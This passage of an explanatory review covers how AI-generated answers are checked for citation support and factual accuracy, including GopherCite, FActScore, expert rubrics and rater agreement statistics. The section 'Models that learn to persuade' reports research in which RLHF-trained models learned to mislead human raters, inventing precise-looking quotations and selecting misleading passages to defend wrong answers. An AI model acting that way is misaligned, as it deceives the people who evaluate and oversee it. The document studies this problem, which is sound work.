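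| Fresh bread is moister than the air, so it dries out and hardens. | Page B | A statement that bread hardens as it dries out, but nothing about the air |
| An airtight container slows both changes. | Page C | The same advice |
| A slice of bread in the tin keeps homemade cookies soft. | None | |

- Under a whole-answer rule, the answer fails and scores 0, because the pages don't support everything in it.
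- Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Only the sentences citing pages A and C have full support.
- Citation precision is 2/3, or 67%. Page B gives partial support, and no other citation supplies the missing part.

If the model also cited a page D stating that fresh bread is moister than the air, pages B and D together would support the second sentence, and both would earn credit. Recall would rise to 75% and precision to 100%. The answer would still fail the whole-answer rule because of the tip about storing cookies.

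Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. A model can get perfect precision by citing a single page for its safest sentence, or improve its recall by attaching dozens of pages to every sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which is 57% for the original four-sentence answer.

The researchers used these measures to audit four commercial search engines in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 questions to each, including Google queries, Reddit questions and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Raters scored how helpful each answer seemed before they saw its citations, and then checked the citations.

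| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Raters found YouChat the most helpful, although only about one in nine of its sentences had full support. Answers that raters found more helpful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied sentences from the pages they cited, which kept the citations accurate but brought in text that didn't answer the question. The figures describe early products and can't be applied to current ones, but they show that answers that seem helpful can lack good evidence, which is a reason to measure both.

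Recall was so low partly because Liu and colleagues required a citation even for obvious facts such as "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. WebGPT's contractors could have accepted that sentence as common knowledge. An answer made up mostly of familiar facts could therefore score well under WebGPT's definition and badly under Liu and colleagues' definition.

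### Splitting an answer into single claims

A sentence can also be too large a unit to score. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for short biographies and had people check every claim. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

InstructGPT made a first attempt at dividing each biography into claims, and people corrected its work. A second group of people then labelled each claim "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant", using the English Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

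supported claims / all claims,

and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, 71.5%.

The published percentages show that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator and so lower a system's score. They made up a large part of PerplexityAI's output because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Leaving them out would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%, so the published score understates how often its relevant claims matched Wikipedia.

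Claim-level scores give credit for partly good answers. In one of the paper's examples, two biographies score 66.7% and 10%, although both would get 0 under a whole-answer rule. Researchers can also see where the mistakes are. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography, and ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely known people to 16% for the most obscure.

But the score measures only the claims a system makes, so a biography with only a correct birth date gets 100%. Every claim also has equal weight, so inventing a criminal conviction lowers the score as much as getting a middle name wrong. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, also weights claims equally. The method works best when the facts are clear and the reference source doesn't contradict itself, which is why Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia.

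Splitting an answer into claims can also lose meaning. "She moved to Paris after winning the prize" splits into "she moved to Paris" and "she won the prize", which could both be true even if she moved first. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries partly for this reason, since statements that a source supports individually can mislead when a model combines them.

Claims that are too large cause the opposite problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when an automatic splitter left a compound statement whole, the checking model tended to accept the statement even if the evidence supported only part of it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) acknowledges that neither extreme is ideal, because a smaller claim carries less of the context needed to understand it.

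Researchers have tried to split answers into claims more carefully. *TriQua* (2026) instructs a model to interpret the answer using the question and its context, and to keep only claims that can be checked. *DecMetrics* (2025) includes a test of whether the claims split from a statement together cover everything in it. That test would catch the error if the splitter dropped "after" from the sentence about Paris. It wouldn't help if the splitter kept a claim about the order of events but the rater misjudged it.

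Citation measures can be applied claim by claim. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, asked models to answer questions about videos and cite the exact times when the evidence appeared. People picked out the sentences that needed evidence, split them into claims and checked the citations for each. The combined score multiplies citation quality by coverage, which is the share of those sentences with any citation. If the score left out coverage, a model could do well by citing evidence for one easy fact and leaving the rest uncited.

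On one of the two datasets, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 86% but a combined citation score of only 16.3 out of 100. The citation score is rough because people rated just ten responses per model on each dataset, but the model clearly got answers right without showing where the evidence was.

### Marking against expert criteria

None of these measures detects what an answer has left out. If someone asks whether a town should buy electric buses and the answer never mentions the cost of chargers, every sentence in it can still be fully supported. Raters can catch such omissions if an expert lists beforehand what a good answer must contain.

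The 2025 benchmark *ResearchRubrics* does this for 101 research questions, with about 26 criteria for each. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a research system, the criteria cover explicit and unstated requirements, how well a report combines its material, and how well it cites its sources. The criteria also carry different weights. In a simple weighted scheme, a report's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If an expert gives the cost of chargers a weight of 5 and two minor points a weight of 1 each, a report that covers only the minor points scores 2/7, or 29%. With equal weights, it would score 67%.

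The same technical report describes DeepResearch Bench II, which has 132 tasks based on investigative articles by experts. A criterion passes only if the system's report contains the required fact or inference and matches any required number. If the supporting sentence cites an article on the benchmark's blocked list, the criterion scores −1, presumably to stop systems from finding the expert's article and copying the answers.

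The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) advises experts to put one requirement in each criterion and word it so that a marker can check it objectively. A criterion such as "discusses costs and explains the risks well" breaks both rules, because an answer might meet only half of it and markers could disagree about what counts as "well". The report also describes accuracy as difficult and expensive to check in long, open-ended answers. For professional subjects, the developers asked experts to choose questions with a fairly limited range of solutions.

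Some researchers reuse criteria to avoid writing a new list for each question. *DEER* (2025) has a shared list of 101 items for judging expert reports, such as whether the report includes what the user requested and defines its scope. But a general list can't require a report on electric buses to mention chargers. *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses requirements that are specific to a type of report rather than to a single question, and draws them from expert reports of that type. It leaves the validity of a report's arguments out of the combined score because the rules for judging validity need more testing.

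Criteria can also miss errors that the other methods check for. A report can meet all 26 criteria and still contain a dozen false statements that no expert thought to forbid. Unless some criteria cover citations, it can also state every required fact but cite pages that don't contain them.

### Matching the scheme to the answer

The table shows the three choices for each scheme. With expert criteria, the marker mainly compares the report with the list of criteria, so the report itself is the evidence.

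| Scheme | Unit judged | Evidence allowed | Response asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | Whole answer | Quote on the screen | Yes or no, and a preference |
| WebGPT | Claims, then whole answer | References on the screen | Level of support, then a preference |
| LaMDA | Whole reply | Any known source | Yes or no |
| Sparrow | Whole reply | Passage on the screen | Yes or no, and a preference |
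| Attributed QA | Whole answer | One Wikipedia paragraph | Yes or no, in two stages |
| Citation recall and precision | Sentence and citation | Cited web pages | Yes or no for a sentence; full, partial or none for a citation |
| FActScore | Single claim | English Wikipedia | Supported, not supported or irrelevant |
| Expert criteria | One requirement | The report | Usually pass or fail |

For short answers, a yes-or-no rating of the whole answer works well because there are few claims to track and a partial answer, such as half a date, doesn't help the person asking. The two-stage AIS test is better when an answer depends on earlier conversation. GopherCite's plausibility label is still useful alongside it for catching replies like the one about strawberries.

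A whole-answer rule becomes too strict as answers get longer. Suppose each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported. An answer with three claims passes 94% of the time, but one with 35 claims, about the length of ChatGPT's biographies, passes only 49% of the time. Systems with many more errors would almost never pass, so the rule couldn't distinguish mediocre ones from terrible ones.

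Citation recall and precision suit long answers that cite their sources, since raters can check these answers sentence by sentence. Splitting an answer into claims is worth the extra work when sentences are dense with facts, as in biographies, or when researchers need to know which kinds of facts a system gets wrong. Raters should keep the full answer in view while they judge the claims, so that they notice when true statements together give a false impression.

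Raters need expert criteria to score research reports, because omissions matter as much as mistakes and a rater without specialist knowledge is unlikely to notice what is missing. They also need to check the citations separately, because a system can cover every required point with evidence that doesn't support it. Checking a random sample of sentences from each report catches such a system without the labour of verifying hundreds of claims.

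## Can an answer be rated supported and still be false?

A genuine quote can support a false answer. Menick and colleagues measured how often this happened to GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people to repeat myths and misconceptions. Because TruthfulQA comes with correct and incorrect reference answers, raters could judge the same GopherCite answers in two ways. In one test, they saw each answer with its quote and marked it for plausibility and support, as usual. In the other, they saw the answer without its quote, next to the reference answers, and decided whether it was truthful (literally true of the real world) and informative (reducing the uncertainty that the question raised).

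Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The second figure is low because only 22.4% of the answers were truthful, while 96.9% were informative. Even if every truthful answer was also rated supported and plausible, at least 36.9% of all the answers (59.3 − 22.4) received that rating without being truthful. That is about 62% of the answers rated supported and plausible.

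The share would presumably be much lower on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA is designed to provoke false answers. But the quotes don't seem to have made GopherCite more truthful. Gopher, the underlying model, scored 21.2% for truthful and informative answers without quotes, almost the same as GopherCite.

### Red Bull and *Fahrenheit 451*

Menick and colleagues published four of the answers with their ratings.

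| Question | GopherCite's answer | What was in the quote | Supported and plausible? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does drinking Red Bull give you? | Wings | The slogan "it gives you wings", and how the company markets the drink | Yes | No |
| What do firemen do to houses containing controversial books? | Burn them | A summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, in which a fireman's job is to burn outlawed books and the houses that hide them | Yes | No |
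| What percentage of the brain does a human typically use? | All of it | An article debunking the idea that people use only 10% | Yes | Yes |
| What do the lines on your palm mean? | You are a heartless pig | A joke guide to palm reading | No | No |

The Red Bull quote accurately reports an advertising slogan. It supports the claim that Red Bull is advertised as giving you wings, but GopherCite's answer didn't mention the advertising. Similarly, the quote about firemen accurately summarizes Ray Bradbury's novel. "In *Fahrenheit 451*, they burn them" would have been a true answer with good evidence.

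Both answers should have failed under GopherCite's definition, which required raters to reject any answer they knew to be false. The raters' comments suggest they knew these answers were false. They may have taken the questions to be about the slogan and the novel, which is a natural reading, since someone who asks what firemen do to houses with controversial books probably has the novel in mind. Some of the gap between 59.3% and 22.2% may therefore come from different readings of the questions. The raters didn't accept every answer that matched its quote, since they rejected the joke about palm lines.

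Menick and colleagues explain that the instructions mentioned truth, but the training data contained no cases like these, so the researchers' quality checks never showed how raters would handle slogans or fiction. This should be fairly easy to fix by searching for questions that produce such errors and adding them to the instructions and the screening test.

The other cause is the task itself. GopherCite has to quote a page, so the true answer has no evidence if no page in the search results denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings. The false answer has a slogan that a rater could just about accept as evidence. GopherCite could find a quote for the true answer about the brain because that myth is widespread enough that people have written articles refuting it. Requiring a quote favors the false answer when it is too silly for anyone to have refuted in print. Menick and colleagues suggest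 also letting a model argue from common sense, but raters would then have to judge the argument.

### Bad sources and selective quotes

GopherCite took quotes from whatever pages Google Search returned, and the researchers did nothing specific to keep out untrustworthy pages. An answer backed by an accurate quote from an unreliable page could therefore be rated supported and still be false. A list of approved websites would help only a little, because even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, as Menick and colleagues point out, and no list would cover every subject.

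In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from expert forums to ten more recent models with web search, then had GPT-4o-mini classify 761,495 of the resulting citations. It judged that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source and that 27.1% pointed to the wrong kind of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. For 19.8% of the citations, the kind of source was the only fault, so a rater who only compared the answer with the page would have passed them.

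The models that reported their sources accurately tended to choose worse ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations and used unsuitable sources in 30.1%, while GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% and used unsuitable ones in 8.0%. A benchmark that measured only support would put Claude Haiku well ahead of GPT-5. These figures don't show how many claims were false, because a claim taken from a blog can be true and an official page can contain errors.

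A model can also mislead by quoting selectively. It might cite a study that found a treatment effective when several later studies failed to repeat the result. The rater sees a real finding and has no way of knowing about the later studies. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model look for quotes that contradict the answer.

An answer rated supported can also mislead when experts or the public disagree. A model can quote one side and present its view as settled, or present a majority opinion as fact. A contrary quote would reveal the disagreement, but the researchers still expect this problem to need separate work, including work on how society handles such disputes.

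Other claims can't be proved by any short quote. To support "No US president was ever an AI researcher", a model would need to check every president's occupations. To support "Less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", it would need to count the articles that do. A strict rater would reject both claims even if they were true. A lenient rater might accept a page that merely asserts them, but would then accept similar false claims just as readily. For the claim about presidents, an opposing model could look for a counterexample, and its failure to find one would be some evidence that the claim is true. This wouldn't work for the claim about plants, because no single article could disprove it.

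### Should raters search for themselves?

Raters who could search the web might find later studies, the other side of a dispute or a website's reputation. Menick and colleagues didn't ask raters to search, even on TruthfulQA. They showed raters the reference answers so that they wouldn't be responsible for outside research, but this is possible only when a benchmark has an answer key.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who checked the sources got better at deciding when to rely on an AI system's answer, though they still sometimes relied on it when they shouldn't have.

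In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked information that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Those who saw a relevant passage were about as accurate as those who had the full text, and faster. Those who saw a language model's explanation were also fast, but they noticed fewer of the tool's errors. This is good evidence for using short passages to judge support. It is weaker evidence for using them to judge truth, because participants had to decide whether the tool had extracted the information correctly, and the document itself might have been wrong.

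Searching also takes time. WebGPT's contractors needed about ten minutes for a full comparison even with the references in front of them, and a search for contrary evidence has no clear stopping point. Two raters may also disagree only because they found different pages. Researchers could reduce these problems by running one search per question and showing every rater the same results, along with the name of the quoted website and the paragraphs around the quote. Raters would then also see some evidence that the model didn't choose.

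### Changing the source changes the score

The choice of evidence can matter more than the differences between the models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one small language model with five methods meant to make models more accurate. The original and retrained models then wrote short biographies. A program called VeriScore split the biographies into claims and checked each claim against ten web search results. The researchers then repeated the check using only the subject's Wikipedia article as evidence.

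When the same biographies were checked against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision (the share of claims with support) fell from 35.1% to 14.0% for the original model, and by about twenty percentage points for every model that wrote long answers. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, but Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web did.

The order of the models changed too. On the web check, two of the retrained models, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the original. On the Wikipedia check they scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. Their web scores had been close to the original's (34.2% for FactGRPO against 35.1%), so a small change was enough to reorder them.

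When some models state more obscure facts than others, their ranking can depend on whether raters check claims against the web or Wikipedia. Suppose two models each make 20 claims about a local politician. The web supports 14 of model A's claims and 12 of model B's. Most of model A's claims are about council votes that only the local newspaper reported, and Wikipedia supports only 4 of model A's claims, compared with 6 of model B's. Model A leads by 70% to 60% on the web but trails by 20% to 30% on Wikipedia, although the same claims are true in both cases.

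Neither percentage is the share of claims that are true. Both methods treat a true claim with no supporting page the same as a false one, an error that a narrow set of sources tends to cause. They can also accept a false claim if a page repeats it, and a broad set of sources leaves more room for this error.

VeriScore also makes mistakes of its own. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims using the same search results, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on whether the web results supported a claim only 78% of the time, so giving raters identical evidence doesn't remove disagreement. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, so the precision figures are probably too low. The researchers' labels still measure support rather than truth, because they had to judge from the evidence and ignore what they knew.

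GopherCite's scores from human raters also varied with the source. On Natural Questions, the best of 64 drafts scored 80.0% when the system could quote the whole web and 74.8% when it could quote only Wikipedia. First drafts scored lower with the web (50.4%) than with Wikipedia (58.3%). With 115 questions, chance could explain both differences, but they are large enough to make it risky to compare systems that draw on different collections of pages.

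A support score should be reported with the source used to check the answers. ChatGPT's FActScore, for example, measures support from English Wikipedia. GopherCite selected its own evidence, so its score also depends on how well it can find a convincing quote for a wrong answer.

### Models that learn to persuade

Menick and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method rewards answers that people are likely to approve of, so the language model may learn to be convincing instead of correct.

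*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had to choose between two possible answers to each question and argue for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the correct answers, so the researchers could check both the model's answers and the raters' judgments.

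The raters were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. They earned $3 for each correct judgment and $1.50 for each incorrect one. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

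The researchers trained one version with a reward model built for this task and another with a general reward model based on votes from a public chatbot website. They also ran a programming experiment in which ten students had ten minutes to test each program.

| Experiment | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
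| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward and 9.4 with the general one, but the models' accuracy barely improved. On the reading questions, raters used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so the increase wasn't due to laziness.

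The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They made fewer obvious slips, such as arguing for one option and then the other, and their evidence looked better. In one case, a model invented quotations with precise economic figures, and a rater agreed with it because of those figures. The models also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to favour the wrong answer. Raters struggled with these even when they checked the passage.

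The raters were experienced readers with a financial incentive to be right, so payment and some skill don't protect raters from persuasion. But the task was very hard to do in three minutes. Even before RLHF, the raters were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time or more capable raters would have reduced the effect. They found that a model rewarded for actual correctness misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

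GopherCite couldn't have invented quotations, but it could have picked misleading ones. Choosing among drafts by their reward-model scores also favors convincing ones. The control conditions on Natural Questions don't rule out this problem, because the weak evidence in them wasn't chosen to persuade raters. A better control would pair each wrong answer with the most persuasive quote the system could find for it.

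### Do irrelevant citations win people over?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports that people trusted AI-written search results more when they included references, and that invented or broken references raised trust as much as valid ones. In the randomized experiment, 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults, read results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines and rated how far they trusted them.

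The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects, and it was stronger among people without a college degree. GopherCite's raters, who were all graduates, might therefore have been somewhat less susceptible to it. Their task also differed, because Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted a result, not whether its references proved it.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

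Participants looked at a citation for only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, although they just had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. They trusted answers whose random citations they had looked at no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that chance could explain). This doesn't establish that checking prevents misplaced trust, because the experiment didn't assign anyone to check, and the people who checked may already have had doubts.

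Irrelevant citations may also affect which answer people prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes for *Search Arena* from users of a public website, who asked their own questions and compared two chatbots' answers. For about 800 conversations, a language model labelled whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. The researchers estimated how the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations related to winning a vote. The coefficients were 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, so users seemed to reward both about equally. This is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that users liked. The voters were also volunteers who weren't told to check anything.

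Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025) collected similar votes on answers to scientific questions and found a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, made by 102 researchers with access to the cited papers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. Both effects are small and could come from the voters' expertise, their access to the papers or the subject matter, which the data can't separate.

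None of these experiments had paid raters judge whether the evidence proved an answer. GopherCite's controls did, and the raters rejected nearly all the answers paired with a random sentence. Irrelevant evidence therefore probably distorts trust and preference ratings more than direct ratings of support. But GopherCite's raters had the sentence on the screen. If raters have to open a web page to see the evidence, some may not bother, so researchers should record whether each rater opened it.

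## How reliable are paid raters' judgments?

When a benchmark has no ground truth, there is no answer key for checking raters' labels, so researchers usually report agreement between raters, which they can calculate from the ratings alone. To measure accuracy, someone has to establish the correct label for at least some of the items, which takes more time and often more expertise. Agreement can be high even when accuracy is low, because raters who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong labels.

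### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement, which is not corrected for chance, is high whenever one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each marked a random 90% of answers "supported" without reading them, they would agree about 82% of the time. Both would choose "supported" for 81% of the answers and "not supported" for 1%.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this. As *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, it adjusts raw agreement for the agreement to be expected from how often each rater uses each label. The formula, which *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) applies to labels for web pages, is

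κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the raters had assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 answers supported and agree on 84:

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
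| Rater A: supported | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater A: not supported | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two raters each reject 10 of 100 answers, but only two of the same ones, so they agree on 84 answers. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. These ratings would be little help in identifying the bad answers. If each rater had instead marked 50 answers supported and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68.

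Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters. For graded labels such as full, partial and no support, a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between "full" and "no support" as worse than one between "full" and "partial".

A low kappa or alpha doesn't always mean that raters disagree much. In *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for testing question-answering systems, one rater marked all 30 statements in an experiment supported and the other marked 29. They agreed on 97% of the statements, but kappa was 0, because when one rater uses only one label, agreement can't exceed the level expected by chance. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated how faithful a system's answers were to their sources. The average was 4.78 out of 5, and alpha was 0.01. The paper attributes the low alpha to the narrow range of scores, not to real disagreement. That is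 probably right, but because the raters found hardly any unfaithful answers, their ratings provide almost no evidence that they could recognize one.

Researchers should publish both raw agreement and a chance-corrected figure, or better still the full table of counts, because either number alone can be misleading. In *Play Favorites* (2025), for example, all three raters agreed on 81% of items, but alpha, the chance-corrected figure, averaged 0.28.

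### Agreement with other raters and with experts

Some agreement figures for the studies in earlier sections were not yet available, and two newer projects offer useful comparisons. In *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), five crowdworkers selected with a 20-question test judged whether documents supported facts in answers to questions about images. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which tests models on long web searches, two people labelled groups of answers correct, incorrect or unverifiable.

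| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a citation supports its sentence | 82% | – |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whether a source supports a conversational answer | 89% | 0.76 |
| Song and colleagues | Whether documents support a fact | – | 0.80 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | Whether a short answer is correct | 86% | 0.73 |
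| *LongSearchEval* | Whether answers are correct | 93% | 0.86 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Which of two long answers is better | 73% | – |

Raters agreed on more than 80% of the questions about support or correctness, but less often on which long answer they preferred. The preference figure counts half an agreement when one rater chose an answer and the other called a tie, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other figures.

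Raters disagree partly because some questions are unclear. Kamalloo and colleagues' two raters differed mostly on questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or had answers that changed over time. One question, for example, was about the corporate tax rate in Great Britain but didn't specify a year. A third rater can decide the label when two disagree, but the question will still be unclear.

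Rashkin and colleagues also compared their trained raters with a consensus of experts:

| Judgment | Agreement among raters | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source support the conversational answer? | 89% | 78% |
| Does the source support the summary? | 89% | 86% |
| Is the conversational answer interpretable? | 96% | 81% |
| Is the summary interpretable? | 80% | 60% |

The raters agreed with one another more often than with the experts on all four judgments. They agreed with the experts no better than chance on whether a summary was interpretable (alpha −0.04). The raters probably shared a more generous reading of the instructions, since they tended to fill in information that a source left out. Someone who saw only the 89% for conversational answers could not know this.

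The measured accuracy of raters' judgments also depends on who checks them. The rating team's project lead reviewed a sample of its judgments on conversational answers and approved 99% of them. The lead and the experts checked different samples, but the gap between the lead's 99% and the experts' 78% is large enough to suggest that the lead interpreted the instructions much as the raters did.

*Play Favorites* used a more independent check, in which a separate team with more expertise and training labelled 210 randomly chosen items. Like the test Menick and colleagues used to screen GopherCite's raters, this check measures how well raters apply the intended definitions. It is weaker evidence of whether they can tell true answers from false ones, because the people who set the standard can be wrong about the facts.

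### When experts disagree

Some disagreements between raters aren't mistakes. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, researchers hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and spent 15 to 30 minutes on a question, including writing a paragraph to explain the choice. Some pairs contained an answer by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and a popular human answer, while others contained two human answers.

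Agreement between the experts (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. These figures are rough because each of these fields had only two or three experts and about 20 pairs of answers. The other three fields had one expert each, so the researchers couldn't calculate agreement.

The experts valued different things. One compared two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert chose the answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes over the one that explained a single theory, and noted that neither answer mentioned genetics. Another expert might reasonably prefer a clear account of one theory. The researchers concluded that the problem is asking for a single overall verdict, and that such disagreement doesn't mean one of the experts has judged badly.

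The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 explanations, while the contractors who had rated WebGPT's answers mentioned it in 20 of 50. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the contractors'. The contractors put more weight on conciseness and specific details, which are easier for a non-specialist to judge. The comparison is loose because the two groups saw different questions and the contractors' explanations were optional and much shorter. Still, it suggests that adding more non-specialists wouldn't produce the same judgments as hiring experts.

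### What can more votes fix?

The formula for three independent votes extends to any odd number n. If each rater is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

| Each rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 68% |
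| 75% of the time | 84% | 90% |
| 90% of the time | 97% | 99% |

If raters are right 75% of the time, a majority vote of three removes more than a third of their errors, and a vote of five removes about 60%. But if most raters get an item wrong, as in the first row, more votes make the result worse.

As in the earlier project on summaries, majority voting helps less in practice than the formula predicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and taking the majority of about 5.5 ratings per item raised this to only 80.6%.

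A mixture of easy and hard items can produce a shortfall of this size, because raters who don't copy one another still tend to make errors on the same items. Suppose 70% of items are easy, and raters are right 90% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 75%. A majority of five gets 99% of the easy items right but only 32% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 79%. With an unlimited number of votes, the majority would be right on every easy item and wrong on every hard one, so accuracy would fall to 70%.

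Raters can also make the same errors because they follow the same instructions. If the instructions don't mention advertising slogans, a fourth or fifth rater is likely to accept GopherCite's answer about Red Bull for the same reason as the first three.

Discussion can correct some errors that voting can't. If one rater notices that a quote leaves out a detail the answer depends on, and two others miss this, the first rater will lose a vote but can point out the omission in a discussion. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on their hardest comparisons and 80% on their easiest, but about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons. In *MARCH* (2025), five graduate students who had discussed ambiguous cases during training agreed perfectly on whether answers were correct and faithful to their sources.

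Discussion between raters makes their agreement a poorer measure of accuracy, because some may defer to a confident colleague. Raters should record their own labels before they talk, so that researchers can see who changed their mind and check whether the new labels were more accurate.

### How rater errors change a score

Raters make two kinds of mistakes, rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones, and these push a system's score in opposite directions. Let g be the true share of good answers, s the share of good answers that raters pass, and f the share of bad answers that they pass. The reported rate is

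r = gs + (1 − g)f

If 80% of answers are good, and raters pass 85% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, the reported pass rate is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.74, or 74%. Out of 100 answers, the raters wrongly reject 12 and wrongly accept 6, so the reported rate is six points too low.

The two kinds of mistakes can also cancel out. If the raters passed 60% of the bad answers instead of 30%, the score would be exactly 80%, even though they would label 76% of the answers correctly instead of 82%.

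Rater errors usually make systems look more alike than they are. With the original error rates, a system with 60% good answers would score 63%, and the true gap of 20 points between it and the first system would shrink to 11. At those rates, raters overstate the quality of systems with fewer than about 67% good answers and understate that of systems with more.

Researchers who know both error rates can reverse the calculation:

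g = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.74 − 0.30)/(0.85 − 0.30) = 0.80. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction needs separate values for s and f, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. To measure them, researchers need enough answers that they know to be good and enough that they know to be bad. If raters pass 15 of 50 known bad answers, the best estimate of f is 30%, but the true value could easily be 13 points higher or lower. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected score anywhere from 74% to 84%.

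The known answers also have to be as hard to judge as the ones in the benchmark. GopherCite's raters accepted only 3.5% of reference answers paired with a random sentence, but they would surely have accepted more of the bad quotes that GopherCite itself selected. If the final labels come from a majority vote, s and f must be measured for the vote, not for individual raters. In the example, a majority vote of three raters whose errors are independent would pass 94% of good answers and 22% of bad ones, and the reported rate would be 79%.

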